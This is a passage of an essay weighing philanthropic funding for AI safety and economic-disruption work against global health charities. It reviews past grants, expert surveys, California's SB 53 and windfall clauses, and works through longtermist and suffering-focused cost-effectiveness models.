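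Until recently there was little money for those questions. In June 2025 Anthropic started an economic research programme with 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*), or at most $2.5 million in total. By October 2026 the company had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, and it said that "bolder approaches may be needed" (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

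In May 2026, the OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million to research on the labour market, support for workers who lose their jobs soon, and new ways to share the gains from AI (CNA, *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*). Humanity AI (2026), a coalition of foundations, opened a $10 million call for community-led projects on three subjects: labour and the economy, education, and the arts.

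OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments total $450 million, about a quarter of the $1.8 billion that the safety funders expected to give in 2026. The comparison probably makes the economic work look better funded than it is, because the commitments may take several years to spend, while the $1.8 billion is one year of expected grants. So among philanthropists, economic disruption now looks *more* neglected than accidents and misuse.

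The comparison is harder to make because governments already spend far more than any philanthropist on unemployment insurance and retraining, and economists have studied automation for decades. If AI displaces a few million workers over ten years, much of that spending and research will help, and Karnofsky's view still seems right.

If human work loses most of its value, these programmes will help much less. Unemployment insurance usually supports people for a few months between jobs, and governments fund it mainly out of wages. Retraining helps only if there is other work to train for. Far fewer people are working out who should own the machines, how to tax them, or how citizens could keep political power if the economy no longer needed them. Even the AI companies' proposals lack detail. Altman has become less enthusiastic about a universal basic income and has suggested instead giving everyone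 a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. In October 2026 the companies still hadn't settled how their plans to share wealth would work or who would choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

The main funders of this work have a stake in its conclusions. An economist who thinks governments should tax AI companies heavily may hesitate to ask one of them for a grant, even if the company would be willing to fund her. Anthropic's fund can't finance a campaign for such a tax because the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Independent donors could therefore have an unusually large impact, particularly by funding policy proposals that AI companies might dislike.

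Neglect is only one of the three factors. Economic work receives a quarter as much funding as safety work, so it is a better use of an extra dollar only if its importance times its tractability is more than a quarter of the figure for safety. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could reasonably doubt that. But if only a quarter of the $450 million, or about $110 million, goes to the long-run questions about ownership and income, the threshold for work on those questions falls to about a sixteenth.

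## What altruists can do, and the harm they can cause

According to premise 4, there is useful work to do now. But work on AI can make things worse. In 2016 Karnofsky worried most that exaggerated press coverage would provoke premature regulation, which could delay useful products or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. If funders promoted research without the support of leading scientists, people might take the subject less seriously.

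Most of these fears have not come true so far. When Open Philanthropy reviewed one of its early grants, it had the impression that press coverage had become somewhat more accurate and sympathetic. Researchers didn't turn hostile either. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in a 2023 survey to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Congress still had not passed binding rules on dangerous models in early December 2026. The European Union had, and someone who thinks its rules came too early could say Karnofsky was partly right.

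His warnings did not include the risk that altruists might help companies build dangerous AI sooner. He even counted slower development as a downside of regulation, because he thought the AI of 2016 did a lot of good and posed few risks. One of the most common criticisms of the movement he helped to fund is now that it sped up AI development.

### When a gain and a loss are almost equally likely

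Suppose a campaign for an AI law has a 55% chance of producing a good law, worth 100 units, and a 45% chance of producing a bad one that does 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 units. A donor who assumed the law would be good would expect 100 units, ten times too many. If she thought the campaign was 20 times as good as her next-best option, it would actually be only twice as good.

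It can therefore be worth paying to find out more before acting. If a careful legal review raised the chance of a good law from 55% to 65%, the campaign's expected value would triple to 30 units.

Donors can still do harm in a neglected field, and the risk may be greater there. When a field is tiny, other people are less likely to notice and correct a mistake than in a crowded one, and a single badly chosen project can shape what outsiders think of the whole subject.

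The main kinds of work can fail at different points:

| Work | How a grant could help | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and surveys | People learn what to expect and plan for it | Someone has to change a decision |
| Technical safety research | Researchers find ways to control AI | Companies have to use them |
| Training | More people are able to do useful work | Trainees have to choose that work |
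| Policy design and advocacy | A law changes what companies do | The law has to pass with its important parts intact |
| Economic preparation | People keep an income after automation | Companies and later governments have to keep their promises |

### Forecasting and surveys

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave AI Impacts $49,310. The planned work was to compare the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023). Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant, together with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, was enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

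AI Impacts ran its first survey of AI researchers in 2016, probably while the grant was still funding the project. The grant summary doesn't mention a survey, but the surveys became the project's best-known work. This is some evidence for letting a capable grantee change its plans.

There have been four so far. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, and Portfolio gives the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people:

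| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, so critics suspected that researchers who were worried about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation didn't mention risk, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of human-level AI also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome.

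The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every *task*. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out how much experts disagree. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

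The surveys have attracted attention. The first was the 16th most discussed research paper of 2017, and TIME (2024) reported later results in an article about Grace. But their value depends on whether they improve decisions. Suppose a survey costs $100,000, roughly what AI Impacts has paid respondents in a single round, and leads a funder to move $5 million to projects that do twice as much good. That gain is worth as much as giving the original projects another $5 million, or 50 times the cost of the survey. If the survey produces only headlines, the gain is zero. Karnofsky found the expert surveys available in 2016 of little use in making his own decision.

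Surveys can also mislead people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but a headline about extinction could leave that out. An official who used the 2024 results to plan might instead expect to have more time than she does, because they came out in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered the questions, and staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented.

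AI Impacts says it has found it easy to raise money for this work, so if one donor had refused, another would probably have paid. Without AI Impacts, somebody else would probably have surveyed researchers by now. A survey published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than AI Impacts's, although its response rate was only 4%. But there might be no series of surveys like AI Impacts's, which has asked nearly identical questions since 2016 and so shows how far researchers' expectations have moved.

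### The 2015 research grants

The money for AI Impacts came from a much larger programme. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute set aside $6 million of Elon Musk's $10 million gift for an open competition (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*). About 300 teams asked for about $100 million in total (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*). In July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of that.

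A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 would have missed the funding cutoff without its money. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy had therefore spent about $200,000 for each project that seemed to be going well. But its money may have achieved less than this suggests, because the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by making the other grants smaller.

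The reviewers thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. Eight more grants went to people or groups close to effective altruism, who might well have done similar work anyway. Grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and taken part in or organised 87 workshops, but these figures don't measure whether the work made AI safer.

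Open Philanthropy also became more worried about relabelling, in which researchers present their existing work as safety work. If a team would have written the same papers anyway, a safety grant mostly frees its other money for other uses. The $100 million that teams applied for is therefore weak evidence that there was $100 million of useful safety work to fund.

The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, but it probably wouldn't have happened in 2015 without Musk, because no other donor was offering as much money. Open Philanthropy might have paid for some of the work after it made AI a priority in 2016, so Musk's gift may have brought much of the work forward by a year or two. The effect on researchers' attitudes is harder to estimate, since interest in AI was rising quickly anyway.

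Successful safety research can also speed up AI development. Christiano helped develop a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, which he saw as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. Companies had strong reasons to find a way to make their models more helpful, so it's unclear how much later this would have happened without safety researchers.

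### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. That October, it gave an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked only on safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more safety research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also expected that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk, and that forecast now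 looks accurate.

The published case for the grant left out whether the grant might speed up AI. Even a small speedup could matter. If the grant brought dangerous AI forward by one week, everyone preparing for it would lose a week. At the 2026 rate of $1.8 billion a year, a week of the field's funding is about $35 million, more than the whole grant.

The money probably didn't decide whether OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI had other wealthy backers and would almost certainly have survived without Open Philanthropy, though it might have had to look for investors sooner. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, over 30 times Open Philanthropy's $30 million. The endorsement may have mattered more, because it signaled to people who worried about AI that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. If some of them then helped build its models, the grant could have sped up AI development more than its size suggests.

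The benefits are just as hard to measure, because board discussions are private. Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress was bad in itself, but thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He left the board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board seat evidently gives less control than it appears to when staff and investors can go elsewhere.

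The grant also shows why Karnofsky was right to worry about an echo chamber. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Someone with no ties to OpenAI might have asked harder questions about speed, though these ties don't mean the decision was wrong.

### Training people

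Karnofsky responded to the worry that nobody can predict what will help by favoring work that would be useful in many scenarios, above all increasing the number of technically skilled people who think about the risks. If one line of research fails, these people can switch to another. Some safety standards are similarly flexible. He told 80,000 Hours that whichever risk people worry about, they should want companies to measure it before releasing a system.

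This is a good reply to uncertainty about the facts. It is less convincing about what trained people will choose to do, because someone who understands how to make an AI system safer often knows a lot about how to make it more capable, and companies pay very well for that. Suppose a programme trains 20 people:

- Fifteen do safety work worth 10 units each, or 150 in total.
- Three leave the field and have no effect.
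- Two help to build more powerful AI and do 50 units of harm each, or 100 in total.

The programme's net value is 50 units, a third of the 150 we would get by counting only its safety researchers. If the two builders each did 75 units of harm, the net value would be zero.

Amodei is the most important example of someone who moved in this direction, although he was already an established researcher. He helped review proposals for the 2015 competition and later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the companies advancing AI fastest. It was also the first to promise to give independent evaluators access. Whether his move did more good than harm depends largely on what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, which nobody knows.

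Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He is one critic who had just quit, and other employees may disagree. But if he's right, filling a company with people who understand the danger won't be enough to slow it down.

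Even so, most people who train for safety work may never build more capable AI. In 2025 only about a tenth of the field's specialists worked on safety teams at the four largest companies. A funder could find out more by following its trainees for five years and counting how many do safety work, how many make models more capable, and how many do neither. The danger is probably smaller for programmes that train government inspectors or lawyers, because those skills are less useful for building AI.

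### Policy and one state law

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Three nonprofits that rely on donations sponsored the bill: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Sponsors there often help to draft a bill and campaign for it. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who warn of danger. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a business worth hundreds of billions.

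Some law of this kind would probably have passed without the three groups. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Several companies were already publishing similar plans voluntarily. The sponsors may have made the law stronger or brought it forward by a year, but the bill might also have failed without them. It is even less clear how many accidents the law will prevent, because a company can publish a plan without changing its practices.

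Early rules can also regulate the wrong things. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If companies learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law won't cover those models until someone changes the threshold. But if legislators wait for a perfect definition, a dangerous model may be built before they pass any law. They can reduce the harm from acting too early by letting officials update the rules, or by having the rules expire unless renewed.

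Campaigns can also turn AI into a partisan issue. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and has 30 from one party and 25 from the other. An aggressive campaign wins five more votes from the first party but loses ten from the second, leaving the bill one vote short. Groups can reduce this risk by working with both parties from the start, though a campaign that avoids offending anyone may also win few votes.

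### Preparing for economic change

In 2020 researchers associated with the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any annual profit above $1 trillion, then earns $3 trillion. It would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each person on Earth. Promises like this couldn't replace most people's wages unless the profits or the share were much larger.

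A company may readily make the promise if it doubts it will ever earn so much, but keeping it would be expensive. OpenAI has already changed a similar arrangement. When it started taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

State attorneys general forced some changes to OpenAI's plans. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the restructuring, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* interview about the final deal that outside resistance had probably made a difference. He may have overestimated the campaign's effect because he was part of it. The attorneys general already had the legal power to intervene, so campaigners only had to persuade them to use it. A windfall clause would similarly need someone outside the company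 with the power to enforce it.

Governments can break their promises too. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The payments are very popular, but in 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut them roughly in half. The cut hurt some families, but most Alaskans also had other income. If people depended on a dividend for nearly everything, the same cut would be a disaster. Plans for income after automation therefore have to cover who can change the payments as well as how large they are.

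### Dependence on donors and AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's income. It was comfortable with the share it provided for OpenAI, but less so for its other grantees in the field. The groups that worked only on safety were therefore more dependent on Open Philanthropy than OpenAI, which was building AI.

A dominant funder's mistake can affect the whole field. If ten funders each supply a tenth of the money and one wrongly decides that economic policy is a waste of time, economists can apply to the other nine. If one funder supplies most of the money and makes the same mistake, many of those economists will have to find other work. Groups may also avoid criticising a funder they can't replace. AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please its funders because money for surveys is easy to find, but that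 argument wouldn't apply to a group with only one possible donor.

Funders can also neglect some concerns without opposing them. Only six of the 37 projects in the 2015 competition dealt with policy or strategy, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have funded any of the six itself. The choice of projects affected who gained experience, though it wasn't crowding out in the strict sense because there was little other money to displace. If a field has hundreds of experts on how models behave and only a few on taxes, its researchers will more easily think of new projects about models.

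Money from AI companies may strengthen that tendency. OpenAI's foundation has committed $25 billion, and OpenAI describes the part that deals with AI risk as support for "practical technical solutions". That description would cover better defences against cyberattacks but not a plan for a new regulator.

Donated shares in AI companies could also fall sharply in value if an AI system caused a major disaster, because investors would probably expect lawsuits and strict new rules. A safety group funded by those shares might then have to lay off staff just as governments started asking for its help. The group could reduce this risk by selling donated shares as soon as it is allowed to and keeping a year's expenses in cash.

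## How the returns compare with those of other causes

An altruist who gives to AI work could have given to something else, so "unusually high leverage" has to mean high compared with another cause. Global health is a good standard because researchers have tested its main programmes in large trials. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives the average cost of saving a life through each of four programmes:

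- Vitamin A supplements: $3,500
- Malaria medicine: $4,000
- Cash incentives for childhood vaccination: $4,500
- Mosquito nets: $5,500

GiveWell (2021) calls its estimates "often highly uncertain", and costs vary by location. It put the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine at about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The calculations below use $5,000 per life, so $1 million saves 200 lives.

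### How much extinction risk $1 million must remove

If we count only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, $1 million spent on AI has to cut the chance of human extinction by about 2.4 in 100 million (200 ÷ 8.2 billion) to do as much good as the health charity.

The required cut is somewhat larger if we count years of life, because the health programmes mostly save young children. If a saved child lives another 60 years and the average person has 40 left, the required cut rises to 3.7 in 100 million. It may be smaller for a very large donor, because the best health programmes can use only a limited amount of money. If further grants cost $8,000 per life saved, the required cut falls to 1.5 in 100 million.

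If returns are logarithmic, this implies a target for the whole field. One million dollars is a thousandth of a $1 billion field, so k must be about 2.4 in 100,000. Doubling the field would then have to cut the chance of extinction by k × ln 2, or about 1.7 in 100,000. If the field spends $1.8 billion, the amount the main AI safety funders expected to spend in 2026, doubling it would have to cut the chance by about 3 in 100,000.

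Nobody can measure changes this small. If we could watch a vast number of worlds like ours, a break-even grant of $1 million would prevent extinction in one of every 41 million. We have only one world, and if it survives, we still won't know whether the grant was the reason. Donors have to guess how large the risk is and what proportion of it the field could remove:

| Chance of extinction from AI | Proportion that doubling a $1.8 billion field must remove |
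|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30% |

Suppose two donors agree that the risk is 1%. One thinks that doubling the field would remove a hundredth of it, which implies a cost of about $1,500 per life saved. The other thinks it would remove a thousandth, which implies about $15,000. The first should fund AI work and the second should buy mosquito nets. No experiment can show which estimate is right.

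Estimates like these tend to be too high for the causes that look best. If someone makes rough estimates for 50 causes and picks the highest, that estimate is probably high partly because of error. The estimate should also subtract any harm from projects that backfire. A donor should therefore want AI work to look several times better than global health before switching to it.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) shows that even the largest funder of AI safety gives to both causes.

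### Why ordinary disruption is harder to justify

Suppose that unmanaged economic disruption would cost 1% of world income for ten years, or about $11 trillion. Reducing the chance of that disruption by 1 in 10 million would be worth about $1.1 million, so a $1 million grant that achieved this would return slightly more than it cost.

But a health charity returns much more than it costs. If we value a life at $500,000, which is roughly 40 years of average world income, the 200 lives are worth $100 million. To match that, the grant would have to cut the chance of disruption by about 9 in a million. The cut needed in the chance of extinction would be about 370 times smaller, because 8.2 billion lives at $500,000 each are worth about 370 times the $11 trillion that disruption would cost.

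Disruption is also more likely than extinction, which narrows the gap. If disruption has a 50% chance and extinction a 1% chance, cutting each risk by a tenth would lower the chance of disruption by 5 percentage points and the chance of extinction by 0.1. The reduction in extinction risk would still be worth about seven times as much.

Since governments already spend heavily on people who lose their jobs, altruists may do better by changing policy than by adding money. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 1% chance of producing a policy that lowers the chance of disruption by one percentage point. Its expected value is 0.01 × 0.01 × $11 trillion = $1.1 billion, or 11 times what the health charity achieves. A campaign with the same chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth 370 times as much, but such a policy may be much harder to find.

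Measuring the loss as $11 trillion also gives a dollar lost by a millionaire the same weight as one lost by a farm labourer. A common alternative is to assume that losing a given percentage of income hurts everyone equally. Suppose the poorest quarter of the world's people earn a tenth of the average income, and the entire loss falls on them. They would lose 40% of their income, and the total harm would be about 13 times as great as if everyone had lost 1%. Extinction would then be about 30 times as bad as the disruption, rather than 370. World income could even rise while most people became poorer, and a measure based on the total would then show no harm.

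A lasting loss of political power could be much worse than a bad decade. Suppose it made the rest of life 10% less valuable for everyone now alive. That would be a tenth as bad for them as extinction, so a $1 million grant would do as much good as the same amount given to the health charity if it cut the chance of this loss by 2.4 in 10 million. If the loss became locked in, later generations would suffer too.

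### What governments should spend

Governments routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should therefore spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. Their calculation has four steps:

1. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This gives a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade.
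2. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would cut the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. The total is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years.
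4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and this alone exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures and think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But the size of the cut is a judgement either way. AI safety and governance also account for only about $10 billion of the spending, while nearly $300 billion goes on biological threats, so someone could accept the result for the whole package and still doubt that the AI part works.

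The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), studied AI separately. His rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

- 0.01, if a 1% increase in spending removes 0.01% of the risk
- 1%, the risk of extinction
- 180, the value of an average American's remaining life divided by a year's consumption

The product is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk. Jones then ran a fuller model 10 million times with different assumptions, still counting only people alive now. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In his central case, lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% makes the best amount zero.

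*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger figure, finding that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on very low estimates of the risk. But the calculation assumes the payment would eliminate the danger, which no real programme can guarantee.

These results don't show that a donor should prefer AI to malaria. A government that followed Jones would keep spending until it cost roughly $10 million to save one more of its citizens. Extinction would kill everyone else too, so the cost per life saved worldwide would be about $400,000, or 80 times the health charity's $5,000. The measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even with the more realistic 0.5-point cut in risk, each life would cost $16,000 to save.

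A donor can do better by persuading the government to pay. If a $100 million campaign had a 1% chance of getting the whole package adopted, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. This leaves out the extra $4 billion that taxpayers would spend in expectation. The donor should subtract whatever good that money would otherwise have done.

### Counting future people

Longtermists also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out. If 100 trillion people would otherwise be born, spending $1 million on AI work has to cut the chance of extinction by only about 2 in a trillion to match the health charity. A cut of one in a billion would do 500 times as much good as the charity. On this view, AI work could be much less effective than its supporters believe and still be the better choice.

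Shulman and Thornley think this reasoning should not guide a democratic government, because it could justify policies that voters would reject. For example, it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, even if this reduced risk only a tiny amount. They propose that governments instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and also spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American contributed $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think could pay for extensive refuges.

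They expect this to reduce the risk almost as much as a fully longtermist policy would, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, so the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

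Private donors don't need a majority to agree with them, so they can give future people as much weight as they like. But they still have to consider how long humanity would last if it survived the danger from AI.

### If later risks stay high

*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses a series of models to show how a high risk of extinction can weaken the longtermist case. The simplest assumes that the value of human life and the chance of extinction are the same in every century. If the risk is 20%, humanity can expect about five centuries of value if it survives this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 1%, humanity can expect about 100 centuries, but removing a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 points, so the gain is still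 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 centuries.

Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth no more when the risk is higher. If we remove one percentage point instead, we gain 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and one century when it is 1%. The gain is smaller in a very dangerous world because humanity, if saved from AI, would probably die of something else.

Thorstad gets a similar result if later centuries are better than this one. In *High risk, low reward*, removing a tenth of this century's risk has these values, measured in centuries like the present:

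| How value changes over time | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows steadily | 0.5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |

If the risk is 20% per century, even an action that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only five-ninths as much as one century.

This objection doesn't affect the calculations that count only people now alive, and Thorstad accepts that some work may be worthwhile for their sake. Even five more centuries, with 8.2 billion people alive at a time, would contain 4.1 trillion years of life, about 12 times what people now alive have left. Longtermists can therefore still value survival more than other people do, but by a factor of about 12 instead of many thousands.

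### If the danger passes

The best reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later, after humanity has learned to handle its new technologies. *High risk, low reward* calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The next table assumes a 20% risk in each century of the dangerous period, and again gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
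|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. In that case, a high risk now strengthens the case for reducing it. In the model, the largest part of the value is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where r is the present risk and N is the number of dangerous centuries. If N is 2, raising r from 20% to 40% makes the same proportional cut in risk about one and a half times as valuable.

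Thorstad doubts three common reasons for expecting the risk to fall:

- Humanity may become wiser. He replies that the changes we can realistically expect are too small. Some countries already have 5% of the world's people, for example, so uniting the world would make safety at most 20 times as important to the government in charge.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner supports this, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared risk comes from new technology. It also assumes that societies allocate their resources well.
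- People may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

These are good replies, but *High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority manage all the other risks. This is the most important possibility for anyone deciding whether to fund AI work. It could make the future much safer, but so could a permanent dictatorship, and centuries under one would be worth less than the model assumes.

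The longtermist case can hold despite a good deal of doubt about whether the risk will fall. Even a 10% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and is followed by a risk of 0.01% contributes 0.1 × 160 = 16 centuries, which is 160 times the 0.1 centuries in the simplest model. However, most of the value then comes from an outcome that probably won't happen.

### When the aim is to reduce suffering

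Altruists who care mainly about suffering need to calculate the returns differently, because they don't necessarily consider extinction the worst outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a future in which AI kills everyone and fills space with machines that feel nothing would be far better than one full of suffering minds. It suggests that AI systems might bring about the second future by creating workers that can suffer, running detailed simulations of animal evolution, or fighting wars that involve huge numbers of conscious minds.

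Suppose one possible future contains a trillion lives of severe suffering, and that $1 million given to another cause would prevent 1,000 such lives. The same amount spent on AI work would match that if it cut the chance of that future by one in a billion. This estimate is even more speculative than the one for extinction, because it also assumes that machines can suffer and that AI spreads into space. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that many theories of consciousness allow for suffering machines, and that most expected suffering probably lies in a few unlikely but terrible futures.

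These altruists may also choose different projects. A system that learned to value conscious life but not happiness might create vast numbers of miserable minds, whereas one whose only goal was to make paperclips might create none. Research that makes AI's values almost right could therefore reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering. Someone focused on preventing suffering might prefer to fund work on avoiding the worst failures, even if it did little to improve humanity's chance of survival.

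### Tiny probabilities

Some people reject all these calculations because the chance of success is so small. A small chance of success can still be worth taking. A mosquito net costs about $6, so at $5,500 per life saved it has only about a 1 in 900 chance of saving anyone, but a donor who buys thousands of nets will almost certainly save some lives. A donor to AI safety can't spread the risk this way, because every grant is meant to prevent the same catastrophe. At the break-even point, even doubling the field would almost certainly not change whether that catastrophe happens.

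Most supporters of AI work think the field can do much better than break even. If doubling the field would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the odds are about as good as those of many ordinary safety measures. If 1,800 donors could double it by giving $1 million each, each donor's share of that reduction would be about one in 180,000. Under a rule that ignores every chance below one in 100,000, none of them would give, even though together they could achieve the full reduction. It therefore makes more sense to judge the donations by their combined effect.

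This reply is weaker when most of the value comes from an enormous future. If a donor multiplies probability by value, a one in a trillion trillion chance of a large enough future can outweigh saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many see it as a reason to doubt the method. The Center on Long-Term Risk answers a similar charge by pointing out that advanced AI and space travel are realistic developments that don't require new physics. That makes it reasonable to take AI seriously, but it doesn't show that a particular donation has a realistic chance of changing the outcome.

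Risk-averse donors may also be worried about different risks. Someone who wants to be confident of having helped would do better to fund mosquito nets. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes might give more weight to extinction than the simple calculation does, and accept that the money will probably achieve nothing.
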